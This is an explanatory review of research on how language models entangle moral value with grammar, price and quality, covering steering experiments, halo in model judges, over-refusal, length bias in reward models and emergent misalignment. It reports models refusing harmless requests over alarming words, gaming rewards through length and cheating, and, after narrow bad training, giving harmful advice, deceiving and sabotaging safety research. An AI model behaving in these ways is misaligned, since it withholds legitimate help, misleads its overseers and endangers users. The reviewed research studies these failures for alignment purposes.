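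The researchers originally asked models to rate the object's "economic value". They then added a definition that specified market price and told the model to disregard moral and emotional connotations. With the definition, OLMo 3.1 32B's correlation between morality and price fell from 0.89 to 0.01, so the model may have originally interpreted "value" differently from the researchers. Ambiguity explains the grammar ratings less convincingly, because the original prompt already told models to consider the number of errors. More than half the models still mixed morality into their grammar ratings when given a definition.

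Step-by-step reasoning removed the grammar effect from every model and the price effect from most. These models must have had enough information to keep the attributes apart, but did not use it properly when they answered without reasoning. This may help explain the good results of GPT-OSS, which was trained to reason before answering. Even with reasoning, the correlation between morality and price was still 0.80 in Gemma 3 4B and 0.68 in Qwen2.5 7B.

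The price results also lack a human comparison, since Cho and colleagues checked the models' answers against retail prices rather than people's ratings. Many people would not know the price of a rare motorcycle or a handmade shirt, and they might guess lower if it appeared beside a crime. The experiment therefore shows that morality distorts some models' price estimates, but not that people would do better.

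### Reversing the moral direction

To see where the mixing occurs, the researchers looked for moral, grammar and price directions inside several open models. They found the moral direction by averaging a model's representations of 48 virtuous acts and subtracting the average for 48 harmful ones. They found the other two in the same way, then measured where each test sentence fell along all three.

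In Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' positions along the moral and grammar directions had a correlation of up to 0.75. The correlation between the moral and price directions was less consistent across layers. It was positive in an early layer but −0.80 in a middle one, even though the model's final ratings of morality and price rose together. The overlap in one layer therefore doesn't reliably predict how the model will answer.

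The next step was to intervene on the moral direction while the model rated grammar or price. If **x** is the model's representation and **d** is the moral direction, scaled to a length of 1, the intervention produces

**x**′ = **x** − *α*(**d** · **x**)**d**

Setting *α* = 1 removes the part of **x** that lies along the direction, and setting *α* = 2 reverses it, so a value of 3 becomes −3. Only *α* = 2 reliably changed the models' moral ratings, so the researchers used it for the rest of the experiment.

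Reversing the moral direction in the best layer raised the correlation between Qwen2.5 7B's price ratings and actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55. Its grammar ratings also moved closer to people's, and Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B showed similar improvements. The intervention did not affect ratings of unrelated attributes such as the size of animals. This is good evidence that activity along the moral direction influences how these models rate grammar and price.

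This result is weaker evidence that removing moral information would solve the problem. Suppose a model's price rating is *p* + 2*m*, where *p* reflects the price and *m* the morality of the story. If half the moral part lies along the direction the researchers found and half is represented elsewhere, removing the first half leaves *p* + *m*. Reversing it gives *p* + *m* − *m* = *p*, because the reversed half cancels the other. The improvement could therefore come from one distortion offsetting another. Cho and colleagues suggest that the models may represent morality redundantly, but they do not know why removal alone was ineffective.

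The intervention also damaged moral judgement, lowering the correlation with people's moral ratings from 0.92 to 0.68 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B. The researchers warn that suppressing morality could have many other harmful effects, so they do not recommend it as a remedy.

The researchers point out that people use the word "good" for acts, sentences and objects alike, which could lead a model to represent these kinds of value similarly. Three models showed the overlap before developers trained them to follow instructions, so training on ordinary text seems to be enough to produce it. Later training may strengthen it by rewarding several kinds of good output at once. The researchers also suspect a link to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in general.

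### Associations that people share

Overlapping directions are not always a defect, because the attributes people use to describe things are closely related. Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly, a method called the semantic differential. People tend to rate soft things as kind and strong things as big. Three contrasts account for much of the variation in these ratings: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive.

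Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, looked for the same structure in two Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used a survey in which 1,750 Americans had rated 360 words on 32 scales. To find a model's direction for each scale, they took ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "terrible", and averaged the difference between the two words' representations across the pairs.

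The positions of the 360 words along these directions correlated with people's ratings on every scale, with coefficients from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8. Scales that were closely related in the survey also tended to have overlapping directions in the models. Three components explained more than 45% of the variation among the 32 directions in the smaller model and more than 33% in the larger one, compared with about 9% if all the directions had been perpendicular. In both people and models, the most important component was roughly the contrast between good and bad.

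This overlap affects attempts to steer a model. Kozlowski and Boutyline took the representation of a word, such as "piano", and pushed it along one direction by a third of its length. They then asked the model to describe the word on each of the other scales. A push towards "beautiful" made the model more likely to call a piano soft. Geometry predicts such spillover. If *θ* is the angle between two directions and *L* is the size of the push, the word's position along the second direction changes by

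*L* cos *θ*

If two directions have a cosine of 0.4, pushing a word 10 units along one also moves it 4 units along the other. The more two directions overlapped, the more a push along one changed the models' answers on the other's scale. This spillover was smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, but so was the effect of a push on the intended scale. The larger model therefore seems harder to steer in general and does not necessarily keep the attributes further apart.

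Some of this spillover may be reasonable. Someone who learns only that an instrument sounds beautiful might also expect it to sound soft. An earlier paper, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025), tested the effect of forcing the directions apart in the vectors that models assign to words before any further processing. A mathematical transformation that other researchers had used to reduce spillover also lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20%. The overlap evidently contains information about how people relate the attributes, and making every direction perpendicular would remove it.

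### Sharing associations but failing to ignore them

A model can therefore learn the same associations as people and still do worse than them at judging one attribute alone. The survey measured how attributes go together across ordinary words. In the test with sentences about morality and grammar, the two attributes were deliberately unrelated, and the task was to judge only one of them. A person may associate good deeds with good things in general, yet ignore the deed when checking the grammar.

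To ignore the deed, a model has to correct for the overlap, much as a readout can recover an object's size by subtracting the effect of its brightness. It could then use the same overlapping directions both to reproduce human associations and to give accurate grammar ratings.

Kozlowski and Boutyline report that the semantic directions of Qwen3 32B resemble human associations much as those of the Llama models do. In experiments by Cho and colleagues on the same model, the morality of a sentence shifted its position along the model's grammar direction, but the model's grammar ratings correlated at only 0.04 with people's moral ratings. The model seems to correct for the overlap when it rates grammar. Its price and moral ratings correlated at 0.34 when it answered at once, but at 0.04 when it reasoned step by step. GPT-4o was similarly flexible with numbers. Their digits affected its similarity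 ratings but hardly ever its choice of test tube.

Morality and grammar are also unusually easy for people to tell apart, which is why Cho and colleagues chose them. But many moral words combine a description with a verdict. Calling an act "cruel" says something about the suffering it causes and also condemns it. Philosophers call such concepts thick. It is less clear how to separate the two parts of a thick concept correctly, because "cruel" without any disapproval might no longer be the same concept.

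The semantic scales offer some indirect evidence about how closely people connect description and evaluation. Kozlowski and Boutyline left out the scale from trustworthy to untrustworthy because it was too similar to the one from true to untrue, although calling someone trustworthy is plainly praise and calling something true need not be. The difficulty of writing sentences in which morality and pleasantness vary independently also suggests a close connection. But these associations do not show whether a person could judge how much suffering an act caused while ignoring whether it was justified. Testing that would require crossed examples like those for grammar, with people and models rating the same ones.

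### Halo in model judges

Developers often use language models to score writing on several criteria, such as fluency and relevance. If an overall impression affects all the scores, they give less separate information about each criterion. Psychologists call this halo, meaning that a rater's scores correlate more strongly than the rated items justify.

Early results for model judges were discouraging. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, damaged texts in 18 ways, each aimed at particular aspects of quality, and found that models confused the criteria. They had first drawn up a consistent classification of 11 aspects, to reduce the chance that vague definitions caused the confusion. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, describe such confusion as a lack of discriminant validity, meaning that a score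 for one criterion partly measures another. As an example of careless instructions, they note that of three studies that used models to judge fluency on the same benchmark, only one used the benchmark's definition, and one gave no definition.

A more recent comparison, *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), is more favourable to models. It found that two model judges separated four criteria for summaries about as sharply as human experts did, though they grouped the criteria differently. Crowd workers barely separated the criteria, giving each summary nearly the same score on all four. A model trained on scores like these has little chance to learn how the criteria differ.

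Similar scores on different criteria do not prove halo, since a well-organized essay may also be well argued. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tried to allow for this in an audit of 12 model judges. He used a statistical model to predict each score from the quality of the essay, the severity of the judge and the difficulty of the criterion. He then measured halo as the average correlation between the prediction errors on different criteria. Errors are correlated if, for example, a judge that scores an essay higher than predicted on grammar also tends to score it higher than predicted on argument.

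Sunkavalli registered his hypotheses and main analyses before collecting the data. In the planned comparison, the models scored 977 Portuguese essays on five criteria, while the human figures came from trained raters who had scored two sets of English essays. He later had 11 of the models score the English essays too, to compare them with the human raters on the same material.

| Comparison | Halo in models | Halo in trained people |
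|---|---|---|
| Planned, with different essays | Average 0.26, range 0.15 to 0.49 | 0.00 to 0.07 on one set, 0.26 on the other |
| Added later, first English set | Median 0.19, range 0.07 to 0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Added later, second English set | Median 0.37, range 0.27 to 0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

The planned comparison suggested slightly more halo in the models than in the people, but the result only just passed the threshold Sunkavalli had set. After seeing it, he added a second comparison in which models and people rated the same essays, and this one suggested more halo in the people. No model showed more halo than the more affected of the two people on either set of essays. Sunkavalli concludes that there is no credible evidence that models show more halo than trained people, but he does not conclude that they show less, and he considers the question unresolved.

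The later comparison may exaggerate halo in people. The same human raters had a halo of 0.00 to 0.26 when analysed alone, but 0.36 to 0.59 when analysed with the models. The joint analysis combined two people with 11 models, so its estimate of an essay's quality probably depended mostly on the models. A person who liked an essay more than the models did would then appear to score it too high on every criterion, which would count as halo.

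### Asking about one criterion at a time

A simple way to reduce halo is to ask for each score in a separate call, so that the judge considers only one criterion at a time. Sunkavalli tried this with six inexpensive models on some of the Portuguese essays. The median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six models improved. He had not planned this test in advance either, but the drop is large.

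Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, note that psychologists have documented the halo effect in human ratings since Edward Thorndike's work in 1920, and that other researchers therefore recommend judging criteria separately. Rao and Callison-Burch ran three language models with one criterion per call and with the whole list at once. Their main conclusions about the models' accuracy compared with cheaper classifiers were the same either way. This is compatible with Sunkavalli's result, because making a judge's errors less alike does not necessarily make them smaller.

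Separate calls keep one score from influencing the next, but the model still reads the whole item each time, so the item's other attributes can still affect the score. In the experiments by Cho and colleagues, the models rated only one attribute per prompt, yet the moral content of the sentences affected their grammar ratings. Likewise, a model scoring only the honesty of a reply would still read its rude words. Clear definitions and step-by-step reasoning may help more with this problem.

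A judge with little halo may still be a bad judge, since even random scores would have no halo. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well seven models judged whether a scientific claim went beyond its evidence. Some edits to the claims, such as a change of style, left the correct verdict the same, while others, such as extending a claim from one river basin to all of them, changed it. The researchers set the judges' cut-offs so that irrelevant edits rarely changed a verdict. The judges then kept their verdict after about 95% of the irrelevant edits, but changed it after only 32% of the edits that should have changed it. A test of whether a judge separates honesty from politeness therefore has to check that the honesty score moves when honesty changes, as well as that it stays the same when only politeness changes.

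## How do value-laden concepts extend beyond their training cases?

Developers teach a model concepts such as harm, quality and good conduct through examples and ratings, in which each concept usually appears alongside other features. Harmful requests often contain violent words, and good answers are often longer than poor ones. A programmer who hides security holes in a client's software probably has other faults too. When a concept appears without its usual feature, or the feature without the concept, a model may judge by the feature, as the honesty readout did when it classified a rude truth as dishonest.

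### Harm and alarming words

Someone who asks how to kill a Python process wants to stop a computer program. A model that declines because of the word "kill" is over-refusing, or refusing a harmless request. If a model gave harmfulness and alarming wording equal weight in a single score, any cut-off that made it refuse a calmly worded request for help poisoning someone would make it refuse the Python question too.

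Models that refuse more harmful prompts also tend to refuse more harmless ones. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.836 between the two. But any imperfect detector of harm would produce this pattern if its cut-off moved, so the correlation does not show that wording is the cause.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, changed the wording of prompts without changing the request, and tested eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Adding one unrelated harm word to the end of each of 130 harmful prompts raised the refusal rate by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. In harmless prompts that a model had refused, replacing one word with a synonym that had no association with harm lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points. Replacing an unimportant word changed them by at most 2 points.

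The synonyms are better evidence than the added words. When the researchers added sexual terms and slurs to the end of harmless prompts, nearly all the refusals treated the added word as part of the request, and a person might also hesitate over a question that ended in a slur. Yet Qwen3.5-4B refused more often even when it could reliably name the word that did not belong in a separate conversation. Step-by-step reasoning, which the researchers had switched off, might have helped, as it did when models rated grammar.

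To find out what the words did inside the models, Zhang and colleagues crossed 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, such as "bomb" and "garden". For prompt *p* and word pair *w*, they split the difference between the two representations into

*D* = *μ* + *A*ₚ + *B*_w + *I*ₚw

where *μ* is common to all cases, *A* depends on the prompt, *B* depends on the word, and *I* depends on the combination. Different harm words mostly pushed the representation the same way, along *μ*. Subtracting 1.5 times this shift removed 41 to 92% of the extra refusals, and adding the same amount to unaltered prompts produced new ones. The direction therefore affects refusal, but the experiment does not show whether the model also comes to represent the request as harmful.

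### Recognizing harm and refusing

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) looked for a difference between judging a request harmful and refusing it by examining a model's representations at two points in the prompt. At the end of the user's instruction, representations grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the whole prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. For some requests that the model refused, the representations at the first point resembled those of harmless requests. The error in these cases seems to occur between judging the request and refusing it.

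Pushing a representation along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request. To distinguish the two effects, the researchers added a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

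This shows that the directions do different things. It is weaker evidence that the refusal direction doesn't change the model's judgement, because models also use "No" to refuse. When a reader raised this point in the discussion of the researchers' summary, the researchers replied that the direction may promote refusal words rather than a concept of declining.

In another result, which does not depend on that test, training models to accept harmful instructions barely changed their internal representation of harm. In Qwen2, a detector based on this representation caught 75% of harmful prompts disguised by persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a model built to detect unsafe text.

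Separating harm from refusal can also be a weakness, since some attacks suppress the refusal signal but leave the harm signal intact. *HARC* (2026) therefore trains models to couple the two signals, and reports better safety without a loss of general ability. Coupling them too tightly might interfere with tasks such as forum moderation, where a model has to recognize threats without refusing to read them.

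### How often do current models refuse harmless requests?

The refusal rate depends heavily on the requests. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses 1,319 harmless requests phrased to sound risky, and finds refusal rates from 3.5% to 87.4% across the settings tested. Anthropic's tests, which cover sensitive but appropriate requests in seven languages, give much lower rates. The table shows results from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1. The first figure in each cell is for the model alone, and the second is for the claude.ai website, which adds its own instructions.

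| Model | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% / 99.53% | 0% / 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% / 98.54% | 0.09% / 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% / 99.20% | 0.59% / 1.54% |

The website's instructions made every model safer but also made it refuse more harmless requests, as lowering the threshold for refusal would. This trade-off differs between models. On the website, Fable 5.1 was safer than Sonnet 5 and refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI likewise reports that GPT-6 Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer unnecessary refusals.

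Anthropic ran these tests without the separate classifiers that screen requests in its products. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that the earlier Claude Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Such refusals show little about the model's own concept of harm, because they may come from the classifiers.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) found similar signs of company policy. It used 47 sets of three protein-design prompts that differed only in the target: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one from the most tightly controlled organisms and toxins. Across 19 models, refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. Nearly all the refusals from Anthropic's models carried the same policy code, which suggests a standard response rather than case-by-case judgement. Grok 4.20's refusals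 tracked the risk best, although it ranked only seventh in how often it refused. A model's overall refusal rate therefore does not show how well it distinguishes harm from the features that usually accompany it.

### Quality and length

Developers often train language models with a reward model, which learns from people's choices between replies and then scores new ones. Thorough replies tend to be longer than careless ones, so a reward model can learn to reward length. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal and colleagues found that in three settings, most of the increase in reward during training came from longer replies. A reward based on length alone reproduced most of the improvement from ordinary reward models.

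Optimization makes a small confusion worse because it searches for replies that exploit the confusion. Suppose the true value of a reply *x* hundred words long is *x*(4 − *x*), which peaks at 200 words and falls to zero at 400. If people compared only replies of up to 200 words, they would always prefer the longer one, and a reward model might learn the score 2*x*. This score ranks every pair in the training data as people did. A language model optimized against it would write longer and longer replies, and at 500 words the score would be 10 and the true value −5.

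Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured such a decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model as a stand-in for people's real preferences and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they picked the reply that a smaller model scored highest out of many, the true score followed

*R* = *d*(*α* − *βd*)

where *d* measures how far selection has moved the replies from the original distribution, and *α* and *β* are fitted constants. The score rises until *d* = *α*/2*β* and then falls. Their experiment shows that imitation scores fail under pressure, but does not trace the failure to length or any other single attribute.

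Style can mislead reward models. *RM-Bench* (Liu et al., 2024) paired correct answers with subtly wrong ones and varied how detailed and heavily formatted each was. When the wrong answer had the more elaborate style, even leading reward models scored the correct answer higher only 46.6% of the time on average, slightly worse than guessing. Newer reward models may do better.

One remedy is to give the reward model separate scoring heads that read from a shared representation. In *ODIN* (2024), Chen, Zhu and colleagues trained one head to correlate with reply length and another to be uncorrelated with it. They then discarded the length head and used the other to train a language model. This nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and the resulting model gave better replies.

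The method also discards any real connection between length and quality. If their true correlation is 0.5, a score uncorrelated with length can have a correlation with quality of at most √(1 − 0.5²), or about 0.87. A correlation of zero in the training replies also doesn't guarantee that the head will ignore length in much longer ones. Separate heads help most when the shared representation already distinguishes the attributes and the training data include short good answers and long bad ones.

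### From insecure code to bad advice

A model can treat incidental features, such as length or alarming wording, as the value itself. It can also extend one narrow kind of bad behaviour to others, which is called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues described this effect in 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant that supplied insecure code without warning the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers, such as harmful advice or the view that AI should enslave people, about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

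The relevant attributes are the security of the code, the intention behind it and goodness in general. A control experiment separated them by having the user ask for insecure code to use in a class. The code was as insecure as in the original experiment, but the model did not become broadly misaligned. Insecure code was therefore not enough to cause broad misalignment, and the models that did become misaligned seem to have generalized from the apparent ill will of an assistant that hides a flaw from its user.

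In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner and colleagues obtained stronger effects by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Up to 40% of answers were misaligned, and 99% were coherent. Soligo and colleagues found a direction for misalignment in one such model, as described in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Removing this direction also greatly reduced misalignment in models trained on other data, so different kinds of bad advice had apparently changed the models in much the same way.

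### Fused values or a learned character?

Cho and colleagues suspect that training on insecure code makes models broadly misaligned because the models had already fused several kinds of value. The training would shift or reverse a value direction that other kinds of good share, so they would change too. They present this idea as untested. They found that Qwen2.5 models strongly mix morality with grammar and price, and Soligo and colleagues found their direction in the same model family, but one family cannot show that the two effects go together. A better test would check across many models whether those that mix values more before the training become more broadly misaligned after it.

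The misaligned answers are coherent, which counts against the simplest version of the idea. If training reversed everything that models represent as good, the answers should also become less grammatical. For the idea to hold, moral attributes such as honesty and concern for the user would have to be fused mainly with each other. Cho and colleagues did not measure these attributes separately.

The main rival explanation is that the model learns a character, or persona. A language model learns to imitate many kinds of people from ordinary text, and later training selects a helpful assistant from among them. An assistant that hides security holes is more like a villain than a helpful expert with one odd habit, so training on such examples makes the model act like one. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes earlier evidence for this explanation. A feature in the model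 responds to quotations from morally questionable characters, and it can strengthen or weaken the misalignment. The paper proposes that the training also damages the model's ability to represent distinct characters.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and adjusting them nearly restored misaligned models to normal. The web documents that best matched the features contained stories of villains and domination. Training on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but training on questions and answers derived from them did. This fits the persona account, because the assistant itself speaks as the villain only in the questions and answers. But the tests also used questions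 and answers, so the matching format may explain part of the difference.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested whether the persona structure behind broad misalignment exists before the harmful training. Nadaf identified a small set of persona directions in a 14-billion-parameter model and removed them throughout training on bad data. The share of broadly misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Adding the persona component to the model before any training on bad data produced misalignment in up to 45.4% of answers.

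Nadaf's intervention is the closest thing yet to a test of the proposal by Cho and colleagues. The result supports their claim about earlier structure, but does not show whether that structure is a character or a set of fused values. A villain combines many bad traits, so the two accounts may partly describe the same directions. The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have prevented misalignment by blocking learning from the bad examples.

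Zhao and colleagues suggest another cause. Refusal directions are similar across kinds of harm, while harmfulness directions vary more, so training a model to comply with one kind of unsafe request may weaken refusal everywhere. This could explain a general loss of refusals, but not why models trained on insecure code express hostile opinions in response to harmless requests.

A model can also learn the narrow behaviour without the broad one. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo and colleagues added a penalty for changing the model's answers outside the training topic. The model then learned to give bad advice only on that topic, along a direction separate from the one for general misalignment. Without the penalty, training favoured general misalignment, which fitted the data more efficiently and was more stable. These models can therefore separate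 one fault from general badness, but nothing in the ordinary training data requires them to. Simplicity bias can also discourage this separation.

### Inoculation prompting

If the training data leave open why the assistant behaves badly, developers can supply a reason. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour during training, then removes it when the model is in use. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, with an instruction to always speak Spanish. Without the instruction, the trained model wrote in capitals but in English. The instruction had already accounted for the Spanish, so training put less pressure on the model to change its general habits.

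The same method reduced emergent misalignment. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested it on reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating on its task. They report that models that learned to cheat on programming tasks also became deceptive and sabotaged safety research. When the instructions described cheating as acceptable, the models still cheated more than 99% of the time, but broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. The classroom control by Betley and colleagues works in a similar way, since the user's request explains the insecure code.

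Inoculation prompting limits how far a fault spreads but does not remove it. The suppressed trait can also return, and *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) links its return to similarity between a model's internal states. This suggests that a new prompt can bring the trait back without repeating the training instruction. Developers therefore have to test an inoculated model with many prompts, including some that resemble the instruction.

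### Would human-like attributes make values generalize better?

In all these failures, the model groups cases differently from the people who trained it. A model with human-like attributes might therefore extend values as people intend. Shepard's law gives a reason to expect this, because people generalize according to similarity. Suppose a model learns that reading a friend's diary is wrong. If it represents actions as people do, it should also avoid opening a colleague's letters. If it groups actions by the objects involved, it might avoid library books instead.

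In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (2023), Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested whether agents learn human values better when they judge similarity as people do. Their agents repeatedly chose among actions described in text and received rewards based on people's moral judgements. Each agent used its own measure of similarity to predict the value of actions it had not tried. Agents whose similarity judgements were closer to people's generalized better and took fewer harmful actions while learning. The result held for ten kinds of value, including honesty and fairness.

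Some of this success may be because people supplied both the values and the standard of similarity. If they judged two actions alike partly because both were wrong, the similarity judgements already included some of the moral information the agent was meant to learn. An agent given such judgements would learn morality faster even if its other attributes were not human-like. Researchers could check this by asking people how similar the actions are in everything except their morality, though people may find it hard to set morality aside.

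A model can learn well from few examples without representing things as people do. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image models in *Alignment with Human Representations Supports Robust Few-Shot Learning* (2023). Models whose representations were either very similar to people's or very different from them did well, and the models in between did worst. The study tested image categories. For values, a learner that generalizes well by its own standard could be worse than one that generalizes poorly, because it would apply the wrong concept consistently.

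### Whose attributes?

How human-like a model is also depends on which humans it is compared with. In the survey that Kozlowski and Boutyline used, an average of 24 people rated each word on each scale, and the comparison with models used the mean of their ratings. If half of a group thinks that loyalty matters more than honesty and the other half thinks the reverse, the mean can show no preference even though everyone in the group has one.

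People agree about clear moral cases. In experiments by Cho and colleagues, agreement among raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.82 for morality and 0.66 for grammar, but the moral sentences included clear cases such as donating a kidney to a stranger and selling counterfeit cancer medicine. Benchmarks tend to leave out harder cases. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how well models refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The index initially covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It excludes bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the correct response is a matter of judgement.

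The attributes people use to judge things also contain mistakes. Trained essay raters show halo effects, and students recognize anger faster on men's faces than on women's. A model that copied these patterns would be more human-like but less fair. If people rate long answers too highly, a reward model that matches their attributes exactly will too. Human-like structure can therefore keep a model from making mistakes that people would notice, but the model can still share people's own mistakes.

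People sometimes disagree about whether two attributes should be separate. Cho and colleagues worry that a model that confuses moral with economic value might give too little weight to the prosperity that would follow from killing a tyrant, because killing is wrong. Some moral philosophers would reply that the wrongness of an act should count against its benefits. Both sides can agree that a watch costs the same whoever wears it, but they disagree about how far to separate an act from its results. Measuring how people usually represent the two could not settle this disagreement.

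### When fusion helps

If good traits are linked, training one may improve others. Kozlowski and Boutyline suggest that safety-related attributes that share a few directions might be easier for developers to monitor and control. Training a model on insecure code can make its advice worse, and because of the same link, training it on good medical advice could improve its code.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) compared the company's models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many tests of good behaviour. Scores on different tests had an average correlation of only 0.107, so doing well on one test was only weakly associated with doing well on another. But a single common factor explained 28.2% of the variation, more than the 15 to 21% expected by chance. Different kinds of good behaviour seem to be loosely connected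 across these models, though much of the variation is specific to particular tests.

The researchers then replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with conversations in which it was rewarded for 15 traits, including honesty, fairness and openness to correction. Compared with a model that had the same amount of ordinary training, the resulting model did better on 44 of 53 independent evaluations, by an average of 9.1 percentage points, and reliably worse on three.

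In a stricter test, the added conversations were all about health. The resulting model improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Its 3.7-point gain on a test of general misalignment could have been due to chance. When the researchers left health and science out of the added conversations, the model still improved on evaluations of health advice.

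Good conduct in one subject can therefore carry over to others, much as bad conduct does. But the training on health conversations rewarded good behaviour in general, so it does not show whether training honesty alone would make a model fairer. Jagadeesh and colleagues also trained both the improved model and the comparison model to give inaccurate or unsafe medical answers. The improved model's behaviour worsened less, but they have not yet isolated the cause.
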